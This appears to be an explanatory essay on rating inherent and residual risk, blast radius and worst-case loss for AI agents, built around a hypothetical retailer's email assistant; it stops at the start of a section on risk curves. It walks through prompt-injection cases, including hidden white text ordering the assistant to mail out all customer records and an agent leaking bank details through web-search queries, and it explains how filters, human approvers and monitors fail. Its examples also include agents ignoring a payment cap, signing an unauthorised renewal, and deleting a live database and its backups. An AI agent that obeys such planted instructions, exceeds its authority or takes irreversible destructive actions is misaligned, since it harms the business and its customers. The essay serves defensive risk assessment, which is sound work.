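# Residual Risk and Worst-Case Impact in Threat Models of AI Agents

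## Risk before and after controls

Inherent risk is the risk of an activity before an assessor accounts for the controls on it, and residual risk is what remains afterwards. Auditors, public bodies and security teams rate both, and security teams now do so for AI agents, which are language models that choose and carry out actions through tools such as a shell, a database or email. The residual rating often stays high for agents that can reach valuable data or powerful tools, even when there are many controls. This may be because of the agents themselves or because of how people rate them, and an assessor has to look carefully at what goes into each rating to tell which.

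### An email assistant and its threat model

Suppose a retailer gives its customer-service staff an AI assistant that answers mail. The assistant can send messages and query a database of 200,000 customers' names, addresses and order histories. When a customer asks where a parcel is, it looks up the order and replies.

An outsider writes to the same address with an ordinary question about delivery times. Below the question, the outsider adds a line in white text on a white background, instructing the assistant to fetch every customer record and email them all to an address the outsider controls. The language model receives the retailer's instructions and the incoming mail as one run of text, with no reliable boundary between them, so it may obey the line. In a prompt injection like this one, the model follows text in material it reads as if that text were an instruction from its user.

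A threat model is a written account of what could go wrong in one system, how it could happen, how likely and how bad it would be, and what safeguards exist against it. The standard reference for turning such an account into risk ratings is the *Guide for Conducting Risk Assessments*, which the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) wrote for federal information systems. NIST published the current revision in September 2012, long before language models had access to email, but its vocabulary fits the email assistant well enough.

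NIST defines an asset as anything the organisation values, including its reputation, so the retailer's customer records are an asset. A threat is any circumstance or event that could do harm through an information system, and the outsider is the threat source. A threat scenario is a chronological sequence of such events that ends in harm. In this case, the message arrives, the model follows its instructions, the query runs, and the customer list is sent out. NIST also counts non-hostile threat sources, such as human error, equipment failure and natural disasters. An assistant that mistakenly sends one customer another's address is therefore a second scenario for the same asset.

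Likelihood has two parts. The assessor estimates how likely it is that someone will start the scenario within a stated period, which for an attacker depends on intent, capability and choice of target, and then how likely the scenario is to end in harm once it has started. If there is a 60% chance that somebody tries an injection on the retailer this year, and a 10% chance that the attempt gets through, the likelihood for the year is 6%. (All the figures for the retailer are illustrative.)

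Impact is the magnitude of harm to expect from the disclosure, alteration, destruction or loss of information. "Expect" is ambiguous because a leak might expose one record or 200,000. Two careful assessors could rate the impact of the same scenario very differently if one considered the usual case and the other the worst case.

Risk is a function of likelihood and impact, but NIST does not prescribe which function to use. Each organisation chooses its own scales and its own rule for combining likelihood and impact, often a grid. The scales may be money and percentages, words from "very low" to "very high", or bands of points.

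### Kinds of control

A control is any measure meant to prevent, detect, contain or undo a harmful event. The retailer could use several kinds of control, which affect different parts of the rating.

| Kind | Example on the email assistant | What it changes |
|---|---|---|
| Prevent | A filter that blocks mail with hidden instructions | Likelihood |
| Detect | An alert when the assistant runs unusually large queries | Size of the loss, if someone acts on the alert |
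| Contain | A database rule that returns at most 20 records an hour | Size of the loss |
| Recover | A backup from which staff restore deleted records | Size of the loss, for deletion but not for leaks |
| Remove | Taking away the tool that sends mail | Whether this scenario can happen at all |

The right-hand column follows FAIR (Factor Analysis of Information Risk), a method for quantifying risk in which the analyst assigns each control to either the frequency of losses or their size. The FAIR Institute's *Take Another Look at Inherent Risk* gives the example of detection, where more detection reduces the probable loss but does not change the frequency of loss events.

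NIST's guide, by contrast, lets assessors consider controls that limit damage or restore operations when they estimate *likelihood*, along with controls that block an attack. An assessor who follows the guide literally can add the 20-record rule, lower the likelihood rating and leave the impact rating unchanged, even though the rule only reduces the loss. This may partly explain why impact ratings tend to stay the same after controls are added.

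Most controls also fail some of the time. According to ISCA's *Summary of Conforming Amendments SSA 315 (Revised 2021)*, a text from Singapore's professional body for accountants, internal control can reduce the risk of a serious error in the accounts but cannot eliminate it, because people make mistakes, collude, or use a manager's authority to override the controls. The email assistant's controls can fail when an attacker words the injection in a new way that the filter misses, or when a tired clerk approves a message without reading it. Removal is the exception in the table, since an attacker cannot misuse a tool that the assistant does not have.

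### Two baselines for "inherent"

Let R(C) be the risk of a scenario over a stated period when the assessor accounts for the set of controls C. Residual risk is R(C) when C is the set of controls actually in place. Inherent risk is R(C₀), where C₀ is a baseline set of controls, though people disagree about what belongs in it.

According to Slabotsky's *Inherent Risk vs. Residual Risk Explained in 90 Seconds*, the standard definition of inherent risk is the risk that exists in the absence of controls. The State of Tennessee's *Inherent and Residual Risk* illustrates the difference with water running through a filter, where the water above is the inherent risk and the smaller pool below is the residual risk.

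Inherent risk, the risk before any controls, is surprisingly hard to define. The FAIR Institute's *Using the FAIR Model to Measure Inherent Risk* gives the example of a financial firm that rates its treasury as inherently riskier than its staff cafeteria. That comparison is less obvious if the cafeteria has no controls at all, because it would then have no hygiene rules, no refrigeration and no check on whom it hires as a cook. The article also reports that when people who use the term are asked to describe their "no controls" state, they always leave many controls in place. Slabotsky, a risk consultant, found the same with a client, whose inherent rating left out some controls and kept others without saying so, whereas a rating with no controls would have assumed no locks on any door.

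For the email assistant, a baseline with no controls also means no password on the customer database. An outsider could then read the database directly and would have no reason to hide text in an email. The rating would no longer describe the scenario under assessment, which is an attack through the assistant.

In *A Solution for Measuring Inherent Risk*, Jack Jones, the creator of FAIR, tries to rescue the standard definition. He had long argued against its baseline of no controls, but he concedes that it is too deeply rooted in the profession to dislodge. Using ransomware as his example, he proposes setting the probability of the event within twelve months at 100%. The loss is then either the whole value of the business, since a company that loses its key data and has no backups or paper trail closes, or the sum of the worst-case figures for each form of loss. An assessor can defend the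 resulting number, but it no longer distinguishes scenarios very well. Jones notes that many scenarios will come out at the value of the business, and that the 100% may be reasonable for any cyber event. If likelihood is 100% in every scenario, inherent risk is the same as worst-case loss.

An alternative baseline is the set of controls that exist today, which Slabotsky attributes to Jones as the more realistic choice. Inherent risk is then the current level of risk, and residual risk is what remains after *additional* controls. The FAIR Institute's piece on measuring inherent risk recommends a position in between, defining inherent risk as the risk that exists when key controls fail. The analyst measures the current risk, identifies the most important controls, and reruns the analysis without them, singly or in groups.

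To see how the choice affects the email assistant, suppose each leaked record costs the retailer $50, so a leak of the whole database costs $10 million. Today the retailer has a filter on incoming mail and an alert on large queries. The filter cuts the yearly likelihood of a leak from 60% to 6%, and the alert usually lets staff shut off the assistant after about 40,000 records, a loss of $2 million. The retailer plans to have a person approve outgoing mail that contains customer data, and hopes this will cut the likelihood to 1%. It rates an average yearly loss above $1 million as high and one below $50,000 as low.

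| Baseline | Inherent risk | Residual risk |
|---|---|---|
| No controls at all (Jones's sum of worst cases) | 100% × $10m = $10m: high | 6% × $2m = $120,000: medium |
| Key controls fail (no filter, no alert) | 60% × $10m = $6m: high | 6% × $2m = $120,000: medium |
| Existing controls | 6% × $2m = $120,000: medium | 1% × $2m = $20,000: low |

These figures are yearly averages, so they do not show how high losses could be in a bad year. One report rates the assistant's risk as falling from high to medium, while another rates the same assistant on the same day as falling from medium to low. The first team counts $120,000 as residual risk, and the second counts the same amount as inherent risk. A reader who sees only "residual: low" cannot tell whether the approval step exists yet. In the bottom row it does not, so the residual figure there is a forecast of how the step would work once it is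 in place.

The middle row seems the most useful of the three for an agent, because only it shows how much depends on the filter and the alert. The assessor does have to write down which controls count as key, and others can then dispute the list.

Inherent risk is still a useful idea. Organisations use it mainly to decide where to look first, and rough judgements are enough for that. The FAIR Institute's piece compares a database full of sensitive consumer information with one that has none. The first clearly has more inherent risk of a confidentiality breach, even without a calculation. Rough judgements become a problem when someone turns them into numbers and calculates with them.

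### The audit formula and the subtraction

Auditing has a formula that does calculate with inherent risk. Study notes for the profession's examinations, such as aCOWtancy's *ACCA AA Syllabus B. Planning And Risk Assessment*, give it in this form:

audit risk = inherent risk × control risk × detection risk

Audit risk is the risk that an auditor approves accounts containing a material misstatement, meaning an error or fraud large enough to matter. *AS 1101*, the current standard from the PCAOB, the US regulator of public company audits, defines its components. Inherent risk is how susceptible an item in the accounts is to such a misstatement before the auditor considers any related controls. Control risk is the risk that the company's own controls will not prevent or catch the misstatement in time. Detection risk is the risk that the auditor's procedures will also miss it.

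The word "related" narrows the baseline. An auditor who rates a line of the accounts sets aside only the checks on that line and does not have to imagine a company without locks or payroll. This makes the auditing baseline closer to "key controls fail" than to "no controls at all".

The factors can be multiplied because they form a chain of conditional probabilities. Inherent risk is the chance that a misstatement arises, control risk is the chance that the company then misses it, and detection risk is the chance that the auditor misses it too. PCAOB's *AS 2315*, on audit sampling, gives an example in which the auditor will accept a 5% audit risk and sets inherent risk at its maximum of 100%. The auditor judges that the company's controls would catch a large misstatement about half the time, so control risk is 50%. Detection risk can then be at most 0.05 ÷ (1.0 × 0.5), or 10%. The standard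 splits detection risk into two factors, one for the auditor's broad analytical checks and one for the detailed tests. If the analytical checks would miss 30% of such misstatements, the detailed tests may miss up to a third of those, since 0.30 × 0.33 is about 0.10.

AS 2315 warns that the model is not meant as a mathematical formula that includes every factor, and AS 1101 says only that audit risk is "a function of" its components. For the email assistant, residual likelihood corresponds to the product of the first two factors, because detection risk concerns an outside auditor's opinion and has no obvious equivalent in the retailer's day-to-day defences.

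Every factor in the formula is a probability. The formula accounts for whether an error is large enough to be material, but not for how far it might exceed that threshold. Better controls can therefore lower audit risk only by making a material misstatement less likely to be missed. An assessor who applies the formula unchanged to security has nowhere to record a control that reduces the size of the loss.

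Outside auditing, organisations commonly use a cruder method. They score the inherent risk and the controls, then subtract the second score from the first. The FAIR Institute's piece on measuring inherent risk gives a typical example, in which an inherent risk of 8 minus a control score of 4 leaves a residual risk of 4. Some organisations multiply instead, and 8 times 50% also gives 4. Both calculations keep the columns of a risk register consistent with one another, but none of the numbers are measurements.

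The scores rank risks without defining how much worse an 8 is than a 4. If each point stands for the same amount of money, going from 8 to 4 halves the risk. If each point doubles the risk, the same drop cuts it by 94%, and if each point multiplies it by ten, by 99.99%. A control score of 4 could mean any of these reductions, and the register doesn't show which.

No one has observed the starting score of 8 either, because the retailer has never run its business without controls. That score is a guess, and the result depends on it. FAIR Institute adds that an inherent risk score usually combines many scenarios, while each control affects only some of them. The mail filter, for example, does nothing to stop an employee from copying the database onto a memory stick, but the calculation still subtracts the filter's points from the total.

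Attackers also respond to controls by waiting, picking another target, committing more resources, or changing method, which NIST calls threat shifting. We therefore can't assume that a filter that stopped nine in ten of last year's injections will reduce the risk from next year's by any fixed amount.

A real measurement would use subtraction to find the filter's effect, not the residual risk. The retailer can copy the assistant, fill the copy's database with invented customers, and attack it with the filter on and again with the filter off. The difference between the two success rates is the filter's effect on those attacks. The first run gives the residual figure directly, so no inherent score is needed beforehand. This test is far easier to run on a software agent than on a treasury department, so subtracting scores is harder to justify for agents than for most other things people rate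 this way.

### Is a narrow permission a control?

All these definitions assume that an assessor can distinguish the controls from what they protect. For agents, this distinction is often unclear, and it is hardest to draw for permissions.

Suppose the retailer changes the login the assistant uses to query the database. The old login could read the whole customer table. The new one can read only the record of the customer whose message the assistant is answering, and the database enforces this limit whatever query the model writes. A successful injection now yields one record and costs $50, instead of up to 200,000 records and $10 million. What is the inherent impact of the new assistant?

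If the permission restriction is a control, the new assistant's inherent impact is $10 million, because without the restriction it is as dangerous as the old one. Its residual impact is tiny. This reading has good support, since Jones lists "access privilege restrictions" among the preventive controls he assumes are absent from his no-controls state.

If the permission is part of the system, the inherent impact is $50. The European Court of Auditors' definition also supports this reading. It ties inherent risk to the nature of an entity's activities, operations and management structures, and handling one customer at a time is arguably a different activity from working with access to the whole table. NIST has a similar category, the predisposing condition, which is a standing feature of a system or its surroundings that makes harm more or less likely once an attack begins. One example is a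 computer with no outside network connection. NIST also notes that an organisation without database software is not exposed to attacks on databases. The category doesn't fit exactly, because NIST defines these conditions by their effect on likelihood, while the narrow login changes the amount of harm.

The FAIR Institute's two databases raise the same problem. The one without sensitive information counts as inherently safer for confidentiality, but someone may have kept that information out for safety. In that case, its absence is a control, and an assessor estimating the risk without controls would have to assume the database contained sensitive information.

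Both readings have problems when applied consistently. Removing a filter simply means switching it off, but removing a restriction on access has no definite meaning, because there is no natural level of access to fall back to. Without its narrow login, the assistant might be able to read the customer table, read every table, write to them, or administer the retailer's servers. Any agent could in principle have been given any permission, so an assessor who consistently removes access restrictions will rate every agent's inherent impact as catastrophic, which brings back the cafeteria problem.

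A more practical danger of counting the permission as part of the system is that the assistant enters the register with a low inherent rating. Organisations use that rating to decide which systems to examine, so nobody examines the assistant. Six months later, a developer widens the login's access so that the assistant can answer questions about family accounts. The old rating no longer applies, but no control is recorded as having failed. NIST notes that any assessment is valid only for a limited time, which is especially relevant to software whose access a developer can change in an afternoon.

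Intention does not settle what counts as a control either. If a control is a measure meant to prevent or limit harm, a login narrowed for safety counts as one, but an identical login that is narrow because nobody needed more access does not. Two identical assistants could then have different inherent ratings just because their developers had different intentions, which would be strange.

A workable convention is to treat the permission as a control whenever it could fail or change while the rest of the assistant stays the same. The register would then name the permission and the broader access that would replace it, listing the impact as $50 while the one-customer login is in place and $10 million if the assistant gets the old login back. This applies the "key controls fail" baseline to a permission and states the limits that any estimate of the blast radius (how far harm spreads from one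 compromise) depends on.

How the narrow login is classified also affects the usual explanation for high residual ratings, which is that controls make harm rarer and usually smaller but don't change the worst outcome. If the login counts as a control, the explanation is false for this assistant, because the login cut the worst loss from a single injection by a factor of 200,000. The explanation holds only if the login counts as part of the system, because the reduction is then not attributed to a control.

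## Worst-case impact and blast radius

The one-customer login cut the worst-case loss per injection from $10 million to $50, but only if the database enforces the login as the engineers intended and nothing in the one record helps the attacker get into anything else. Every worst-case loss figure depends on assumptions like these. Assessors often leave them out, so "worst-case loss" can refer to very different amounts of money.

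### Four sizes of loss

Suppose the retailer's assistant doesn't yet have the narrow login, and the retailer splits its 200,000 customers into two databases of 100,000, north and south. It runs a separate copy of the assistant on each database, with its own login. The alert on large queries is still there. An injection then gets past the mail filter and takes over the northern assistant.

| Quantity | What it assumes | Loss |
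|---|---|---|
| Typical loss | Staff react to the alert about as fast as they usually do | 40,000 records, $2 million |
| Loss if containment holds | Nobody reacts, but the northern login opens only the northern database | 100,000 records, $5 million |
| Loss if containment fails | A mistake in the permissions lets the northern login open both databases | 200,000 records, $10 million |
| Largest conceivable loss | Everything goes wrong, including things outside the assistant | The value of the business, say $80 million |

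The typical loss is the median of the losses that many successful attacks would cause. The other three figures are maximums, and each depends on its assumptions.

People are most likely to mistake the typical loss for the maximum when they describe what a control does. For example, an alert may reduce the typical loss to $2 million, but the loss is still $5 million on a night when nobody reads it. A report that says the alert "limits the impact to $2 million" therefore understates the worst case.

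An $80 million loss requires a longer chain of events. For example, a clerk might once have pasted a password into an order note, which the attacker finds and uses to get into the payment system. Customers then leave, and the company closes. Nobody can rule this out, but almost any system the retailer owns could lead to the same outcome. We therefore learn little about the assistant in particular from the largest conceivable loss. Jones's inherent ratings have the same problem when they all equal the value of the business.

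### Where "blast radius" comes from

A blast radius is the distance over which an explosion does damage. Engineers who run large cloud services borrowed the term for outages. It was in use by 2018, when Amazon Web Services (AWS) gave a talk titled *How AWS Minimizes the Blast Radius of Failures* (recommended in USENIX conference slides, 2024).

AWS's *Reducing the Scope of Impact with Cell-Based Architecture* (2023) describes how to limit a service's blast radius by running many complete copies of it, called cells. Its chapter *What is a cell-based architecture?* compares cells to the compartments of a ship, where bulkheads keep the water from a hull breach in one compartment. A routing layer sends each request to a cell according to, for example, the customer's ID. If there are 50 equal cells and one fails, 2% of customers lose the service. More cells mean a smaller blast radius but usually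 a higher bill, and the USENIX slides describe the choice as a balance between the two.

The 2% figure is correct only if the failure stays in its cell. AWS's *REL10-BP03 Use bulkhead architectures* makes this assumption when it describes components outside the boundary as unaffected. The assumption is reasonable for the software bugs, failed deployments and overload that AWS's guidance on cells addresses. But an attacker who controls an agent will look for passwords to the other cells. Accidental failures can also cross the boundary when cells share a component, such as the routing layer, or when an operator installs the same faulty update in all of them at once.

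Let B(A) be the largest loss that one compromise can cause while every limit in the set A holds. Removing a limit from A can raise B(A) but never lower it. For the northern assistant, B(A) is $5 million if A includes the separation between the two databases and $10 million if it does not. If A is empty, the loss is limited only by the value of the business. A reported "blast radius" is therefore ambiguous unless the team also names A.

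When assessing agents, people can easily include a limit in A that does not belong there. For example, if the northern assistant can read a settings file that contains the southern login, the two databases are separate only on the diagram. The UK's National Cyber Security Centre equates the impact of a prompt injection with giving the attacker the agent's tools directly. A cautious assessor would start from that view and include only limits that would still hold if the attacker had those tools.

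Much writing on agents uses "blast radius" more loosely. Help Net Security's *How to prioritize AI agent security by business impact* advises security teams to "know the blast radius" of each agent and lists what to examine, including the agent's permissions, the sensitivity of its data, its exposure to outsiders and whether it has a named owner. The checklist is sensible, but the article never states which limits are assumed to hold. Exposure to outsiders also affects how likely an attack is more than how far the harm would spread.

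### OpenAI's three measures

OpenAI's *Agent security in the enterprise* (August 2026), a guide for corporate security chiefs, defines its terms more carefully. An agent's *reachable surface* is the data and systems it can open, what it can do with them, and where it can send things. The *effective blast radius* is the harm that is still possible when security controls are enforced. The *maximum completed effect* is the worst result the agent can cause before a person or system independent of it must make another decision.

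The reachable surface lists what an agent can reach, not how much would be lost. The effective blast radius corresponds to the loss if containment holds. OpenAI has no name for the loss if containment fails. This seems a real gap, but a team can fill it by removing one control at a time and recalculating the blast radius.

The effective blast radius also depends on which controls count as enforced. Under OpenAI's guide, instructions may guide the model's behaviour, but containment has to come from independent controls. An advisory check, such as a second model that reviews actions, should never be the only protection against an effect that must not occur automatically. The guide is less consistent about how unlikely a harm must be to be left out of the assessment. One page refers to the harm that is still "possible", and the next to its "plausible" scope and severity. For example, it is possible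 that an attacker could break the database's own permission system through an unknown flaw, but many assessors would not call it plausible.

OpenAI illustrates the measures with an agent that summarises customer cases and drafts replies, where a person must approve each reply before it goes out. The approval limits what the agent can send, but by then the agent has already read sensitive records, and the data could still leave by another permitted path.

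Suppose the agent can open 5,000 cases and has a web search tool. A customer hides a prompt injection in one case. The agent opens the case, follows the hidden instructions, looks through the other cases for bank details and puts them into a search query addressed to a site the attacker runs. Then it drafts a polite reply about a late parcel. The clerk sees only the draft, and rejecting it would not recover the bank details, which have already left the company.

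| Set-up | Effective blast radius | Maximum completed effect |
|---|---|---|
| Agent sends replies itself | Disclosure of 5,000 cases | The same |
| Clerk approves replies, web search stays on | Disclosure of 5,000 cases | The same, through the search tool |
| Clerk approves replies, no web search | What a draft could carry past a careless clerk | Reading 5,000 cases and writing a draft |
| Clerk approves replies, no web search, one case at a time | Disclosure of one case | Reading one case and writing a draft |

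The approval step does not reduce the worst-case impact until someone also closes the other exit. Even then, the effective blast radius in the third row depends on whether the clerk's review is a reliable limit, and a clerk who approves 300 drafts a day will probably miss some problems. This is why OpenAI advises limiting both the data an agent can read and its outside effects.

Reading alone also carries some risk. What the agent reads may end up in logs and, if a remote provider hosts the model, may be sent to that provider. Whether this counts as harm depends on the contract and on privacy law, but an assessor should at least know that the copies exist.

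### Theoretical and reasonable worst cases

A theoretical worst case is the largest loss consistent with the facts of the system. A reasonable worst case leaves out outcomes that are too unlikely to plan for. The UK government uses reasonable worst-case scenarios in its *National Risk Register 2026* (2026), a public list of the most serious risks facing the country. The accompanying *A Guide to the 2026 National Risk Register* (2026) defines one as the worst plausible version of a risk, after excluding highly unlikely extremes.

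Officials write the scenario first and rate it afterwards. The UK government's *Health Security Risk Assessment* (2025), which uses a similar method, states that the scenario is not a prediction of the most likely outcome. Assessors estimate how likely the scenario is within five years, and then its impact. For malicious risks such as cyber attacks, the national register uses two years because these threats change faster. Typical events play little part in these assessments. Most British power cuts are short and local, but the register has an entry for a national outage, rated unlikely and catastrophic.

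Software security has a similar convention in the Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS), which rates flaws from 0 to 10. According to the CVSS SIG's *Common Vulnerability Scoring System version 4.0 Consumer Implementation Guide*, the vendor's base score describes a reasonable worst case in an environment with no mitigations, though not necessarily the worst case imaginable. Customers are supposed to adjust the score for their own controls. In one example, a flaw that gives an attacker complete control of a network device scores 9.3, and a firewall in front of the device lowers this to 8.7. The adjustment changes the rating for how an attacker can reach the device, but the three impact ratings for the device stay at "high".

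NVD, the US government's vulnerability database, scores flaws closer to the theoretical worst case when information is missing. If a vendor discloses a flaw without giving details, NVD's analysts score it 10.0.

A threshold can be defined precisely. For a probability p, the worst case at p is the largest loss x such that the chance of losing at least x within the period is p or more. Suppose the retailer, with its two databases, has these yearly chances:

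| Loss of at least | Chance in a year |
|---|---|
| $2 million | 3% |
| $5 million | 1% |
| $10 million | 0.1% |
| $80 million | 0.001% |

At a probability threshold of 0.5%, the worst case is $5 million. At 0.05% it is $10 million, and with no threshold it is $80 million. Suppose the retailer starts testing the separation between its databases every month, and the chance of losing $10 million or more falls from 0.1% to 0.01%. The worst case then drops from $10 million to $5 million at the 0.05% threshold, but stays at $80 million with no threshold. So whether an imperfect control can lower the worst case depends partly on what threshold, if any, the assessor uses.

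A plausibility threshold is useful mainly because it makes risks comparable. Under internal government guidance made public by the UK Covid-19 Inquiry (2024), officials should use a "challenging yet plausible" scenario for each risk so that they can assess all risks consistently. A threshold also keeps planning in proportion, because without one the worst case for every agent would be the end of the company.

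The losses are serious, though, as the British experience shows. In *Written evidence (RSK0092)*, Hilton told a House of Lords committee in February 2021 that it was unclear where the cut-off was or how officials kept it consistent across risks. He also found evidence that the cut-off did not always measure likelihood. When the government chose its scenario for pandemic influenza, the worst case considered was a transmissible bird flu that killed 60% of those infected. According to the epidemiologist Neil Ferguson, whose 2011 testimony Hilton quotes, people felt this was "almost unpreparable for", and the planners used the Spanish flu of 1918 because the health service could reasonably plan for it. The 1918 scenario then appeared in comparisons as if it measured the size of the danger.

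The scale also didn't distinguish among the largest outcomes, because its top level, 5, began at 1,000 deaths or £10 billion. Hilton calculated that Covid-19 would have been a 7 or 8 had the scale continued in the same pattern. The UK government's 2017 register had projected up to 100 deaths from a new infectious disease other than influenza. The House of Lords' *Preparing for Extreme Risks* (2021) concluded that the whole process was biased against unlikely, high-impact risks. The civil servants Hilton interviewed thought the 2017 estimates were justifiable on the evidence of the time, but he points to earlier published research warning that such a disease could kill millions. The 2026 register improves on this by rating a pandemic from an unknown pathogen as catastrophic, with a 5–25% likelihood.

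An agent's risk register can go wrong if someone chooses the "reasonable" worst case because the security team knows how to respond to it. In accidents, the largest losses are usually the rarest. But an attacker who controls an agent aims for a large loss, so once an attack has succeeded, the worst outcome within reach may be one of the more likely ones. A threshold based on the agent's ordinary mistakes would exclude that outcome.

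Hilton recommends a private-sector practice of estimating two worst cases for each risk, one assuming no risk management and one accounting for mitigations. This would suit AI agents, as long as the assessor defines "no risk management". Alongside the figures, the assessor should report the probability below which outcomes were excluded, the period it covers, and the worst outcome excluded.

### Three agents

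A manager's assistant can query the sales database but cannot change it, and the risk register lists it as "read-only, low impact". That rating is correct for damage to the data but doesn't account for disclosure. If the assistant's answers go only to a manager who may already see all the data, the loss is close to zero as long as containment holds. If the assistant can also open web pages, it can send data out in the address of a page it requests, and the whole database could leak. The blast radius therefore depends on all of the agent's connections together. OpenAI recommends reviewing capabilities in combination for this reason, and warns that a connector that is read-only today may gain a write action in an update.

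Backups limit the damage an agent can do only if the agent cannot delete them. Suppose a retailer's maintenance agent has administrator access to the company's servers. Without any attacker involved, it misreads a request to clear out old test data and deletes the live customer database. If last night's backup is in an account the agent cannot access, the retailer loses a day's orders and some hours of work. If the agent can also delete the backups, and does, the database is lost permanently. An assessor who counts the backup as a control without checking the agent's access may underestimate the worst case.

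Suppose an agent pays invoices from an account that holds $400,000, and its prompt instructs it never to pay more than $500 without asking. The agent normally follows this instruction, so the typical loss from a fraudulent invoice is at most $500. But a prompt injection or a misreading can make it ignore the instruction, and then nothing stops it from emptying the account. The effective blast radius is therefore $400,000. The cap would count as a limit if the payment service enforced it.

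Even an enforced cap may limit losses less than it seems to. A cap of $500 per payment still allows 800 payments totalling $400,000, so the retailer would also need a limit on the daily total. Some harm does not depend on the amount spent. OpenAI describes an invoice agent that notices a document-signing subscription is about to lapse and tries to renew it. The supplier and the price may both be within the rules, but the renewal would commit the company to a contract that nobody authorised the agent to sign.

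### Effects that nobody can undo

Teams often measure blast radius by counting the systems an agent could touch. The count is easy to get and can be badly misleading, because it ignores how much of the damage the team could repair. A better estimate of the loss is

loss = Σ dᵢ(1 − rᵢ) + c

where dᵢ is the damage to system i if nobody repaired it, rᵢ is the share of that damage that recovery makes good, and c is the cost of the recovery work.

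Suppose an agent overwrites the settings on 40 servers, and losing them permanently would cost $50,000 per server. The team has backups that reverse 99% of the damage (r = 0.99), so the loss is 40 × $50,000 × 0.01, or $20,000, plus perhaps $10,000 of staff time. Another agent touches only one system, the customer database, but publishes all 200,000 records. Here r is zero, because nobody can make strangers forget names and addresses or delete every copy. That loss is $10 million, more than 300 times the first.

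Some effects are partly reversible. A bank may be able to recall a payment if the company acts quickly. The retailer can replace a leaked password within minutes, but it cannot take back whatever the attacker copied while the password worked.

Whether an effect is reversible also determines which controls can help. If the team can restore what the agent damages, noticing an hour later is usually good enough. With a disclosure, the same alert can only protect records that have not yet been disclosed. In the retailer's typical case, staff shut the assistant off after it has disclosed 40,000 records, and no later response can undo that. Stopping an agent also takes time. OpenAI points out that credentials already passed to another service may stay valid after the task ends, so responders have to revoke them separately. For irreversible effects, the maximum completed effect is the most useful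 of OpenAI's measures because it describes what the agent can finish before anyone can intervene.

The number of affected systems still matters when recovery is slow. A company with backups of the settings on 5,000 laptops may need weeks to restore them all. At a hospital, that delay can cause patients harm that restoring the settings won't undo.

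## The argument that fallible controls leave the worst case unchanged

The usual explanation for high residual ratings, that controls leave the worst outcome where it was, does not fit the one-customer login. It sounds right for a mail filter or for a clerk who approves replies. Written out as an argument, the explanation has three premises:

1. The worst case of a scenario is the largest loss that has a real chance of happening.
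2. A fallible control, meaning one that works most of the time but can fail or be defeated, leaves some path on which it fails.
3. On that path, the agent can reach everything it could reach before anyone added the control.

It follows that the largest loss still has a real chance of happening, although a smaller one than before.

In symbols, let L be the year's loss without the control and L′ the year's loss with it. Let q be the chance that the control fails on an occasion when the loss would otherwise have been x or more. Then

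P(L′ ≥ x) ≥ q × P(L ≥ x)

If neither factor on the right is zero, a loss of x can still happen.

The failure rate q applies only to cases that could cause the loss being assessed, so it may differ from the control's overall failure rate. An alert on large queries might miss half of all small leaks but catch every query for the whole customer table. For the largest loss, q would then be zero and the argument would fail. But an attacker who knows about the alert can extract the table in small pieces, so an assessor would need a good reason to set q to exactly zero.

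### Why prompt injection may never have a complete fix

It is easier to accept that a tired clerk will sometimes fail than that software will, because programmers do sometimes fix a flaw completely. *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, a December 2025 post by David C for the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, compares prompt injection with SQL injection, an older flaw that has such a fix.

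SQL is a language that programs use to query databases. Suppose a shop's website has a box for an order number and builds a query for orders with that number by pasting in whatever the visitor types. If a visitor types "0 OR 1=1", the query matches any order whose number is 0 or for which 1 equals 1. The second condition is always true, so the database returns every order.

The fix is a parameterised query. The website sends the database a query with a gap in it, and sends the visitor's text separately. The database interprets the query before it fills the gap, so it can only treat the text as a value to look up. "0 OR 1=1" becomes an order number that matches nothing, and no other wording can change what the query does.

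Programmers still have to use the fix. According to David C, SQL injection dates from the 1990s but peaked around 2010, and became rare only after a decade of breaches led to better defaults.

A language model has no equivalent of the gap. It predicts the next token (a word or part of a word) from all the text it has received, whoever wrote it. Developers can train the model to give priority to instructions, mark the email as data, or scan it for signs of an attack. These measures help, and David C cites work by Microsoft in which marking the data made injection harder. But they add a distinction between instructions and data that is not built into the model.

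David C prefers to describe the model as a "confused deputy", a privileged program that can be tricked into acting for someone who lacks its privileges. Programmers can fix an ordinary confused deputy, but he calls language models "inherently confusable". He therefore tells security teams to treat prompt injection as a residual risk that no product will remove, and suggests that a system that cannot tolerate this risk may be a poor use for a language model.

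This argument is based on how current models work, and the claim is only that prompt injection "may never" have a complete fix. Someone could one day build a model with a separate channel for data. But the premise concerns only the controls that a company can install today, and for those the case is strong. *With Great Capabilities Come Great Responsibilities*, a December 2025 framework for governing agents, supports the premise for different reasons. It warns that filters trained on past attacks may not recognise new ones, and that two capabilities can combine into a risk that neither had alone.

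Conventional software can fail too, even when its logic is perfect. Suppose the retailer adds a gate that blocks any email containing a document labelled "confidential". *A Policy Algebra for Trust-Preserving Agentic AI Execution* (2026) gives a bound for gates like this:

P(unsafe action allowed) ≤ P(the gate has wrong facts) + P(unsafe action allowed, given correct facts)

A programmer can prove that the last term is zero, but the other term depends on whoever labelled the documents. If one sensitive document in 1,000 has the wrong label, the proof does not protect that document.

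An agent can also do harm that no rule forbids, even when every control works as designed. *Containing the Autonomous Operator* (2026), a security design for agents that run cloud servers, gives the example of a restart that policy allows but that is still the wrong thing to do.

### What the agent can reach after a failure

The third premise is almost obvious for a mail filter. The filter screens mail before it reaches the model and has no effect on the model's tools. Once an injection gets past the filter, the attacker can use the same database login and outgoing mail as if there were no filter, which is why David C equates an injection with direct access to the tools. The same is true of an alert nobody reads and an approval a clerk gives without looking.

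The premise is weaker for controls that can fail in part. Suppose a company splits its records into 100 segments, each with its own login, and an engineer mistakenly gives one login access to a neighbouring segment. An attacker who hijacks the agent now gets two segments, rather than all 100 that the agent could reach before the split. The conclusion holds only if a more complete failure is also possible, such as the theft of an administrator password that opens every segment. Such a failure usually is possible, but the assessor should name it and estimate its probability separately, because it may be much rarer than the small mistakes that show up in testing.

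A control can also add to the worst case instead of leaving it unchanged. In *Containing the Autonomous Operator*, the software that isolates the agent and the software that enforces policy both join the "trusted computing base", the components that the rest of the system's security depends on. A flaw in either gives an attacker a new way in. Likewise, a monitor that keeps a copy of everything the agent reads gives an attacker a second place to steal it from.

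### Risk as a curve

A single risk rating cannot show that a loss has become less likely but no smaller. *On The Quantitative Definition of Risk* (Kaplan and Garrick, 1981), published in the first issue of *Risk Analysis*, defines risk in a way that can show this, with examples from nuclear reactors and trains carrying spent fuel.

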